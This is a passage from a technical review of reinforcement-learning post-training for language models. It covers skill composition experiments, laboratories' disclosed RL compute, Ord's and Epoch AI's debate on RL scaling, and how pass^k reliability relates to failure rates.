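| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | 27–30% | about 15% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

Combining two functions required skill beyond applying each one. If it hadn't, a model that applies one function correctly 90% of the time should combine two correctly about 81% of the time. The model trained on single functions did so less than 25% of the time.

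Training on pairs helped somewhat with longer chains. The model scored 64% on pairs, which corresponds to 80% accuracy per function. At that rate it should solve 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function problems, but its actual scores were much lower.

Rejection fine-tuning used the same pairs, so exposure to combinations alone does not explain the gain. Reinforcement learning also penalises failed attempts, which may partly explain why it worked better, though this comparison does not isolate the cause.

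The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills but had practised combining only string functions solved 35% of problems at the third difficulty level.

It is less clear that the ability to combine functions was absent at the start. Yuan and colleagues report about 5% accuracy on three-function problems before the second stage, and Llama's training data probably included a lot of code with nested function calls. In this experiment, training made a weak ability much stronger and more general. The team also reports large gains in pass@k on difficult combinations where it had been near zero, which is closer to a new ability.

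The team argues that *OMEGA* found little gain on combined skills because its training never rewarded combining them. Their own results with single functions support this, but in the bouncing-ball experiments the model practised only separate skills and still solved 60–70% of the combined problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can merge their parts. But string functions are also simple to chain, and practising them separately was not enough. Alternatively, Qwen may have already learned from other code how to join parts of a program.

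*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that the examples used in earlier fine-tuning matter. Its problems chain together several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them it brought none, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The paper describes this as in tension with the string-function results. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which are easier to solve by chance or with a weak skill. A model that starts with chains of three or more may never succeed and so never earn a reward.

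*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on multi-step problems over single-skill drills. It found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on the skills separately was less useful for learning to combine them.

The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models on Countdown and sorted the solutions by the order of their calculations. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had seen in training and calculation structures absent from it. They mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble with nesting on the right, as in a + (b × (c − d)).

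### Controlling what the model learned in pretraining

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated the pretraining data too. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. In the first experiment, the pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

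The team then applied GRPO to problems from different ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the pass rate rose but coverage within 128 attempts did not, because the starting model could already solve nearly all of them in that many attempts.

Results differed on longer problems. Within 128 attempts, the starting model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved coverage in both ranges, by up to 42%. Training on problems that were familiar or far too hard was less effective.

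Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the conflicting studies, because public mathematics and coding tests resemble material that models have already seen. This explains why coverage stays flat on some tests, but not why it often falls, as it did for ProRL.

A second experiment tested how much a model must know about a subject before reinforcement learning can build on it. In pretraining, the models saw problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. The team varied the number of these two-operation problems, then used both settings equally in reinforcement learning. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve its longer problems. At 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and coverage rose by up to 60%.

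One per cent here is about 100 million tokens, which would be only 0.001% of the data for a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. The experiment does not establish whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

The team also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model keeps predicting text from a narrower set of data. Using data from the 11–14 range, they divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Spending 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass rate on problems in that range. On the hardest problems, 80% worked better, and combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. However, the model sees worked solutions during mid-training, so runs with equal compute can differ in how much information they give it.

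Here too, partial credit for correct intermediate steps, added to the reward for the final answer, raised the pass rate on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4–5%.

### Chess and the returns to reinforcement learning

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measures how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on earlier training. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used GRPO to train them on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

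In 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the pass rate R after a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute C followed

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where L is the prediction error on human games after pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_ref a fixed reference amount of compute. The function f gives the pass rate at C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

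Models with lower prediction error had higher pass rates after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.93 at the lowest reinforcement-learning compute and 0.99 at the highest. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement (g) and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (T). Because the researchers set the amount of pretraining themselves, this is better evidence of causation than a comparison of models from different companies.

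With a small total compute budget, spending almost all of it on pretraining gave the highest pass rate. As the budget for the 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for reinforcement learning by this measure rose from 5% to 32%. For larger models, pass@16 barely changed during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell, so extra pretraining was often a better way to raise it.

Chess also allowed the team to examine the probability of every legal move. If training only sharpened existing preferences, it might raise every probability to the same power α and rescale:

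$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)^{\alpha}$$

π_SFT(a) is the probability of move a after fine-tuning, and π_RL(a) is its probability after reinforcement learning. When α is above 1, likely moves gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones, but their ranking doesn't change. The formula fitted only moderately well. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured.

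The first of these effects on hard puzzles shows that training did more than sharpen preferences. It does not show that the moves were new, because a move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time. Training also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain how the pass rate can rise while coverage stays flat.

The team found the same relationships in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, using 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster.

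### The conditions for a new ability

Several of these experiments changed one part of the training and got a different outcome.

| Task | New ability appeared | Little or no new ability |
|---|---|---|
| HAS puzzles | Partial credit, then all-or-nothing reward | Either reward alone |
| HAS puzzles | Practice on colour patterns first | Practice on comparing numbers first |
| Chains of string functions | Training on pairs | Training on single functions |
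| Chains of finite-field calculations | Some two-part examples beforehand | No such examples |
| Word problems in a second setting | 1% of pretraining data | 0.1% or less |

In the successful cases, the model already had the component skills or closely related ones. It also needed some way to earn a reward before it had mastered the task, so training on problems at the edge of its ability helped.

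Where that edge lies depends on the reward. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts. This rule would have excluded the HAS puzzles, since the starting model solved none within 128 attempts. With partial credit, the model could learn from the same puzzles because some of its programs passed more test cases than others.

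These conditions do not guarantee success. The model never solved a PREPEND puzzle, even though those puzzles also gave partial credit. The conditions also become circular if "edge of ability" means any problem on which training works. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by measuring coverage before training, and a laboratory could do the same.

### From small experiments to large models

The string-function and DELTA experiments used ordinary pretrained models with 8 and 4 billion parameters respectively, so only the tasks were artificial. They show that reinforcement learning can take a model from almost no success to frequent or complete success on at least some tasks. Using a larger model would not invalidate that result, but the numerical thresholds are much less likely to apply to larger models, especially the thresholds from 100-million-parameter models trained only on arithmetic problems.

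Large models have learned from far more varied text, so they probably have the component skills for more tasks. This should make new combinations easier to learn, but it also makes showing that a combination is new harder.

Sun and colleagues also point out that when a large training run mixes many kinds of problem, a hard family may appear too rarely for the model to make the jump to solving it. The HAS run used only 742 training problems. In a random mixture of 136,000 problems, the number in NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL*, they would appear about 183 times less often. At the same batch size, the flat stretch of 450 steps would then last more than 80,000 steps, assuming the other problems neither helped nor interfered. A long run on a broad mixture could therefore miss an ability that a short, focused run would produce.

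## How much compute laboratories spend on reinforcement learning and what it buys

Training a large model on a broad mixture of hard tasks takes long runs, so the prospects for this approach depend on how much compute laboratories can put into reinforcement learning and how much that compute improves their models. Few laboratories publish absolute compute figures. Most give a ratio between two of their own models or a chart with no numbers on its compute axis, and outsiders estimate the missing figures.

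### What laboratories have disclosed

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, 3.8% of pretraining | Disclosed |
| OpenAI o3 | About 10 times as much as o1 | Disclosed for "training compute", read off a chart for reinforcement learning |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, under 1% of pretraining | Hours disclosed, share estimated |
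| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% of pretraining | Estimated |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | More than 10 times as much as before | Disclosed |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About as much as pretraining | Company statement, read off a chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of pretraining, for all post-training | Disclosed |

DeepSeek gives the fullest account. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining the underlying model took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on the same kind of chip, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Khatri and colleagues round R1-Zero's total to 100,000 GPU-hours, which gives their figure of 3.75% of the pretraining total.

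R1, the later model with more readable output, took another 41,000 GPU-hours, plus 5,000 to create fine-tuning data. These figures cover only the final runs. DeepSeek first tried the method on a smaller model but doesn't report how much compute that took.

Outside estimates of reinforcement-learning compute can be far off. *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, cites an estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining, and generated about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's settings make that token count very unlikely. R1-Zero, which used more GPU-hours than R1, made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Even if every attempt had reached the limit, R1-Zero's run would have generated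 only about 0.21 trillion tokens.

A reinforcement-learning run can be large in absolute terms but small relative to pretraining. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA used 140,000 H100 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, more than R1-Zero took. This was still less than 1% of the pretraining compute, because Meta had pretrained the model NVIDIA started from with more than ten times as much compute as R1-Zero's base model. NVIDIA and Microsoft also first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other reasoning models, so part of the reinforcement learning behind them was done on those other models.

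OpenAI gives only relative figures. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reported "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", where inference means using a trained model to answer questions. A chart in the launch video plotted the AIME scores of o1 and o3 against compute, which Epoch AI reads as reinforcement-learning compute. The axis is unlikely to include pretraining, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with one ten-thousandth of the final o3's compute.

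xAI claims the largest share. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and Palazzolo (2025), in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, gives the increase over Grok 3 as tenfold. The evidence that the two stages were about equal is that phrase and a bar chart from the launch. R&D World also reports a claim by xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba that Grok 4 had ten times more compute in reinforcement learning than any rival model. Rivals keep their figures confidential, so this claim deserves little weight.

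*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a budget for post-training (all training after pretraining) of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and search, and trained one general model on their outputs. It then trained the general model for thousands more steps on a mixture of tasks, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of the post-training budget, but the company does not report its share.

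If the 10% refers to V3's original pretraining run, it amounts to at least 266,000 GPU-hours, about 2.6 times R1-Zero's total. A year earlier, V3's post-training had taken 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek's post-training compute therefore grew quickly in 2025 but stayed well below the level xAI claimed.

### Why the first increases were cheap

Suppose that pretraining costs 1 unit and that a laboratory repeatedly multiplies its reinforcement-learning compute by ten.

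| Reinforcement learning, before and after | Total training compute, before and after | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.05 | 1.005 to 1.05 | 1.04 times |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 1.05 to 1.5 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 6 | 4 times |
| 5 to 50 | 6 to 51 | 8.5 times |

If r is the amount of reinforcement learning relative to pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

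which is close to 1 when r is small and close to 10 when r is large.

Early increases in reinforcement-learning compute also brought large gains. R1-Zero's training added less than 4% to the GPU-hours already used for pretraining, and its pass rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

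At the end of 2025, DeepSeek could still expand reinforcement learning substantially without a large increase in its total training compute. If reinforcement learning used 10% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total by only 1.8. For a laboratory that already spent equal compute on the two stages, as xAI suggested it did, the same increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

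Once reinforcement learning takes up most of training compute, it can't keep growing faster than the total. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, whereas the tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3 took about four. Epoch AI expected the slowdown within a year or so.

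Laboratories also need enough suitable problems. Epoch AI says a shortage could stall progress. ProRL shows how this can happen, since its plateau ended when researchers supplied fresh problems. xAI says it expanded its checkable training data from mostly mathematics and coding to many more domains. For V3.2, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents.

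### Ord's exchange rate between training and inference

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning yields little improvement for the compute it uses, and has looked good only because it started with so little compute. He compares raising a model's score through more reinforcement learning with raising it by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning for each answer.

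The main evidence comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1. It has two charts of o1's pass@1 on AIME, one against training compute and one against the compute used to answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic and unnumbered. Ord reads each as covering a hundredfold range, and a labelled version reproduced in his revised paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), confirms this.

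Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. If a tenfold increase adds s_I points for inference and s_R points for reinforcement learning, then multiplying inference by x has the same effect as multiplying reinforcement learning by

$$y = x^{\,s_I/s_R}$$

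When s_I is twice s_R, y = x². A 100-fold increase in inference compute then matches a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, and a threefold increase matches a roughly tenfold one.

The compute estimate depends exponentially on the slope, so small differences in reading the chart change it a lot. A rise from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that slope a gain of 60 points takes 4,300 times the compute. A second chart, from the launch of o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies 7,400 times the compute for the same 60-point gain. A slope of 20 points would imply only 1,000 times. Ord presents 10,000 as a rule of thumb, and the estimates from both charts are within a factor of two or three of it.

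Ord checks the rule by comparing models. To reach a given score, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1, which fits a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on tests of software repair and graduate-level science. This second comparison is weaker support because OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning went into GPT-5, so Ord infers another tenfold increase from the pattern he is trying to confirm. Newer models also differ from older ones in ways other than the amount of reinforcement learning.

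Ord attributes the low returns to how little information the reward provides. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas an all-or-nothing reward carries at most one bit of information about an entire attempt, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long. He estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does. But the amount of information is a poor guide to its value, since R1-Zero improved greatly with little compute.

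### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at a fixed length and also teach it to make use of longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tries to separate these effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet model that he assumes was its starting point.

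| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the hardest MATH problems, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. The company pays for those extra tokens with every question, but pays for training only once. An earlier analysis of the same data, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. It treated the reasoning model's gain with thinking mode switched off as purely an effect of training. Ord objects that even in this mode the model wrote answers about twice as long as the earlier model's.

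Both methods split up a gain that reinforcement learning and longer answers produce together. The earlier model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the second column of gains also depends on reinforcement learning. The two were closely linked in R1-Zero, whose answers lengthened steadily during training. Its accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. Ord's percentages are more useful for estimating the cost of running a reasoning model than for judging how much reinforcement learning contributed to it.

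### What Ord predicts

Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Squaring the 1,000 gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute for one step of this size.

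Starting from Grok 4's cluster, a million-fold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs with five data centres of the same size. The million-fold estimate is the least secure part of the argument, because it is the square of 1,000 and any error in that figure is squared as well. If the right figure were 300, the increase would be 90,000-fold, which would still be out of reach.

In October 2025, Ord expected a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute to bring one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. After that, he expects most gains to come from longer reasoning, which would make each use more expensive.

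Growth can remain worthwhile after it stops being cheap. By Ord's exchange rate, a company can choose between ten times more reinforcement learning and three times more inference. If r is what it has spent on reinforcement learning and D is what it will spend on running the model, both relative to pretraining, the first option costs an extra 9r and the second an extra 2D. Reinforcement learning is cheaper as long as

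$$r < \frac{2D}{9}$$

The limit is 0.22 if running the model costs as much as pretraining it did, and 1.1 if running it costs five times as much. The second figure is slightly beyond the point where the two training stages are equal. Ord notes that leading companies already spend more on running models than on training them, so a company with many users could have good reason to continue for longer than his phrase suggests.

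### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that if a model can solve a task at all with more inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. The reply disputes the estimated size of the difference and how long the extra cost will last.

Its first objection is that the data are only a few points from company charts whose underlying details are unknown. The missing axis numbers matter less now that Ord has found the labelled chart, but the training curves still cover only two OpenAI models on one kind of mathematics test. o3 had reached 88% on that test, so further training could add little to the score even if the model kept improving.

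Recipes have also probably improved since o1. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement-learning compute efficiently when it was a small part of the budget. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO's in Khatri and colleagues' comparison of recipes. In Ord's estimate, doubling s_R from 15 to 30 points would make it equal to s_I, and a 100-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute would then produce the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

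That comparison is only suggestive, because it used an 8-billion-parameter model, far less compute than o1 or o3, and a GRPO run that became unstable. Some efficiency improvements also leave the slope unchanged. xAI reports that it made Grok 4's training six times more efficient. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a sixfold efficiency gain adds about 12 points once, and every later tenfold increase still adds 15.

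Epoch AI argues that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If the price fell tenfold a year, a task that first cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

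This counters the claim that costs will stay high, but only for abilities models already have. New abilities would still be expensive when they first appeared. Epoch AI adds that the trend may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones, because such models tend to be more brittle in other uses.

The reply also points to tasks that a model could not solve with any amount of inference until it had more reinforcement learning. Its examples are many of the long software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For such tasks, the gain from more reinforcement learning cannot be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference.

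Finite tests can't prove that no amount of inference would be enough, but the practical point holds if it would take far more than anyone would pay for. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning makes these tasks possible largely by letting models work through more steps, so solving them is still expensive at first.

### Frontier results in 2026

Frontier models kept improving quickly after Ord made his prediction. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI reports for the period since September 2024. The best score on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according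 to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

These results are evidence against predictions that progress would stop soon after GPT-5. They are much weaker evidence against Ord's view, because he allowed for another jump or two without defining the size of a jump. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so the period that would test his forecast has hardly begun.

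The results also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A new model may have a different pretrained base, new training problems, a better training recipe and more inference compute, and a higher score reflects their combined effect. Even the software around the model can have a large effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9% with a different system for managing its context and no additional training.

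Safety decisions also slowed some training in 2026. OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning runs in August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

A direct test would start from one pretrained model, save checkpoints after known amounts of reinforcement learning, and run each checkpoint with the same range of token budgets on tasks that are still hard for it. The results would show how much a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance at each token budget, and whether that improvement changes as training continues. Ord notes that people at the leading companies could easily separate the two kinds of gain, while outsiders have to compare released models that differ in many ways at once.

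## What more training does for reliability

Raising the pass rate from 98% to 99.8% cuts failures tenfold, though the change looks small on a chart. For someone who relies on a model every day, the failure rate is often more useful than the pass rate. The sigmoid fitted to training runs also implies how much training compute it takes to reduce the failure rate.

### What the sigmoid implies for failures

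Once compute is well past the midpoint, the sigmoid behaves like a power law, and the gap between the pass rate and its asymptote is approximately

$$A - R(C) \approx (A-R_0)\left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^{B}$$

The gap between performance and its ceiling, A, shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), where C is compute, so dividing the gap by ten takes 10^(1/B) times the compute. If A were 1, the gap would be the failure rate, and with the default ScaleRL value of B = 1.92, each tenfold cut in failures would take about 3.3 times the compute.

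Khatri and colleagues also trained their model on mathematics and coding problems together and fitted a separate curve to each. The exponent B was 2.05 for mathematics, which corresponds to 3.1 times the compute, and 1.09 for coding, which corresponds to 8.3 times. These exponents are approximate. For the longest run, B ranged from 1.56 to 1.70 depending on the fitting window, and the implied compute factor ranged correspondingly from 4.4 to 3.9.

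However, none of the fitted asymptotes is close to 1. The next table uses the default curve's B and midpoint, assumes a starting pass rate of 0.30, and varies only A.

| GPU-hours | Failures if A = 1 | Failures if A = 0.99 | Failures if A = 0.61 (the actual fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 7.0% | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| 26,500 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 39.3% |
| 88,000 | 0.08% | 1.1% | 39.0% |

With the actual asymptote, eleven times the compute lowers the failure rate from 42% to about 39%. No amount of further training with that recipe would bring it below 39%.

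The middle column matters for a model that is already good. An asymptote of 0.99 rather than 1 makes little difference at 8,000 GPU-hours but a fourteenfold difference at 88,000. The margin of error on the asymptote, A, was 0.02, which is too large to distinguish the two cases. The margin may be narrower near 1, but Khatri and colleagues had no run in that range to measure it. Wrong answers in the answer key, which more training will not fix, can also keep the asymptote slightly below 1.

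Tan and colleagues fitted a power law directly to the failure rate and found much smaller exponents, of at most 0.135 in the limit of very large models. With an exponent of 0.135, cutting failures tenfold would take about 25 million times the compute. The two results largely describe different quantities. B describes how fast the gap to A closes, while Tan and colleagues' exponent covers all failures, including any that the recipe would never remove. On the default ScaleRL curve, failures fall from 42.1% to 39.9% between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.08, even though B for the same curve is 1.92.

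### Where the remaining failures lie

The pass rate alone does not determine how often a model succeeds repeatedly. For two attempts, the exact relation is

$$\text{pass\^{}}2 = (\text{pass@1})^2 + \operatorname{Var}_j(p_j)$$

where the last term is the variance of the success probabilities across problems. At a given pass rate, a model is more reliable when its failures concentrate on a few problems. It follows that

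$$\text{pass@1} - \text{pass\^{}}2 = \operatorname{mean}_j\,[\,p_j(1-p_j)\,]$$

The right-hand side is the average within-problem variance of an all-or-nothing reward, which is the variation GRPO learns from. The difference between pass@1 and pass^2 therefore indicates how much inconsistency remains for training to use. Problems the model always fails add nothing to this difference.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a real case of such a split. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall pass rate would be 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. A model with a 50% chance of succeeding on every task would have a pass^8 of only 0.4%.

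METR normally runs each task six times, so "always" usually means six successes in six runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. Some of the tasks in the reliable third may well fail in regular use.

Training studies could report this split with little extra work. The ScaleRL runs included 16 attempts per held-out problem, enough to estimate pass^k for any k up to 16, but Khatri and colleagues published the average pass rate instead.

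### How the training signal thins out

As a problem gets easier for the model, failures become rare, and the groups of attempts that contain one become rare too. These are the figures for groups of 16:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups in which all 16 succeed | Groups needed for one with a signal | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 1.2 | 43% |
| 99% | 85% | 6.7 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 63 | 99% |

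At a success rate of 99.9%, about 40% of groups of 512 attempts would include at least one failure. But the model would still fail only once in 1,000 attempts on average, whatever the group size.

The simplified model by Cheng and colleagues gives an idea of the cost. In it, the probability u of choosing a valid strategy grows in proportion to [u(1−u)]². Close to u = 1 this becomes

$$\frac{d(1-u)}{dC} \propto -(1-u)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-u \propto \frac{1}{C}$$

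so every tenfold cut in failures takes ten times the compute, as if B were 1. Dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation would in principle speed this up, since the division enlarges the update when failures are rare. With groups of 16 the benefit fades. Nearly every useful group then contains exactly one failure, and the standard deviation is 0.24 each time.

This model gives a reason to doubt that a B of 1.92, measured on pass rates of at most about 0.6, would still hold at a failure rate of 0.1%. It describes only a single problem, so it does not refute the fitted exponents.

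Some recipes stop training on a problem before the model solves it reliably. ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once its recorded pass rate reaches 0.9, but a model that solves a problem 90% of the time still has a 57% chance of failing at least once in eight attempts. The recorded rate is also a noisy estimate. If it came from a single group of 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves 80% of the time would have a 14% chance of being dropped.

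Dropping these problems raised the average pass rate because lifting a problem from 50% to 90% adds four times as much to the average as lifting it from 90% to 100%. For pass^8, however, the first improvement adds 43 points and the second adds 57. A developer who chooses recipes by their average pass rate may therefore choose one that neglects the improvement from 90% to 100%. Dropped problems can still improve through training on similar ones, but the recipe doesn't train on them directly.

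### Training for repeated success

A developer could make pass^k the training objective. For one problem with success probability p, the gradient is

$$\nabla\,p^k = k\,p^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight. With k = 8, the weight is 7.5 at p = 0.99, 3.8 at p = 0.9 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. Training would concentrate on problems the model nearly always solves, the opposite of what ScaleRL's rule does. One way to implement it would be to reward a set of eight attempts only if all eight succeed.

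But a model with a 50% success rate would earn that reward only once in 256 sets, so this objective makes more sense late in training, after an ordinary reward has raised most success rates. It also doesn't produce more failures to learn from, so finding one at a 99.9% success rate takes as many attempts as before.

*IsoCompute Playbook* varied how it allocated compute but kept the objective the same. On the hardest problems, more attempts per problem improved coverage but reduced reliability, which suggests that the choice of target matters.

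Ordinary training also improves reliability. By a standard inequality, pass^k, the average of p^k over problems, is never below the k-th power of the average p. A model with a pass rate of 99% must therefore have a pass^8 of at least 92%, however its failures are distributed. ProRL's first-attempt success rate of 88% on graph colouring means its pass^2 is at least 77%. At a pass rate of 61%, the minimum pass^8 is only 2%, so the actual value depends almost entirely on how the failures are distributed across problems.

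Developers can also make a model more reliable after training by running several attempts and selecting one, but this takes extra compute with every use and requires a good way to check the answers. The model's own confidence is a poor check after this kind of training, since Jin and colleagues found that it separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly than before.

### Repeated runs of current agents

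Most published evaluations cannot establish how reliable agents are. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, and seldom state the number of runs. Earlier work cited in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents can become more capable without becoming comparably more reliable. That work defined reliability to include consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

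In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents experiment on the pins of an unknown circuit and then try to rebuild it. Each agent attempted 18 tasks twice. GPT-6 Astra passed both times on 5 tasks, or on 7 when it had guidance about the circuit's function. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both times on 6 tasks, with or without guidance. A difference of one or two tasks is too small to rank the models, but neither passed both times on even half the tasks.

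With guidance, the average difference between Opus 5.5's two scores on a task fell from 16.0 to 7.1 percentage points, but the number of tasks it passed in both runs did not increase. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max also had small differences between runs, but only because both of their runs scored near zero. Pass^k requires both consistency and success because consistency is of little value on its own.

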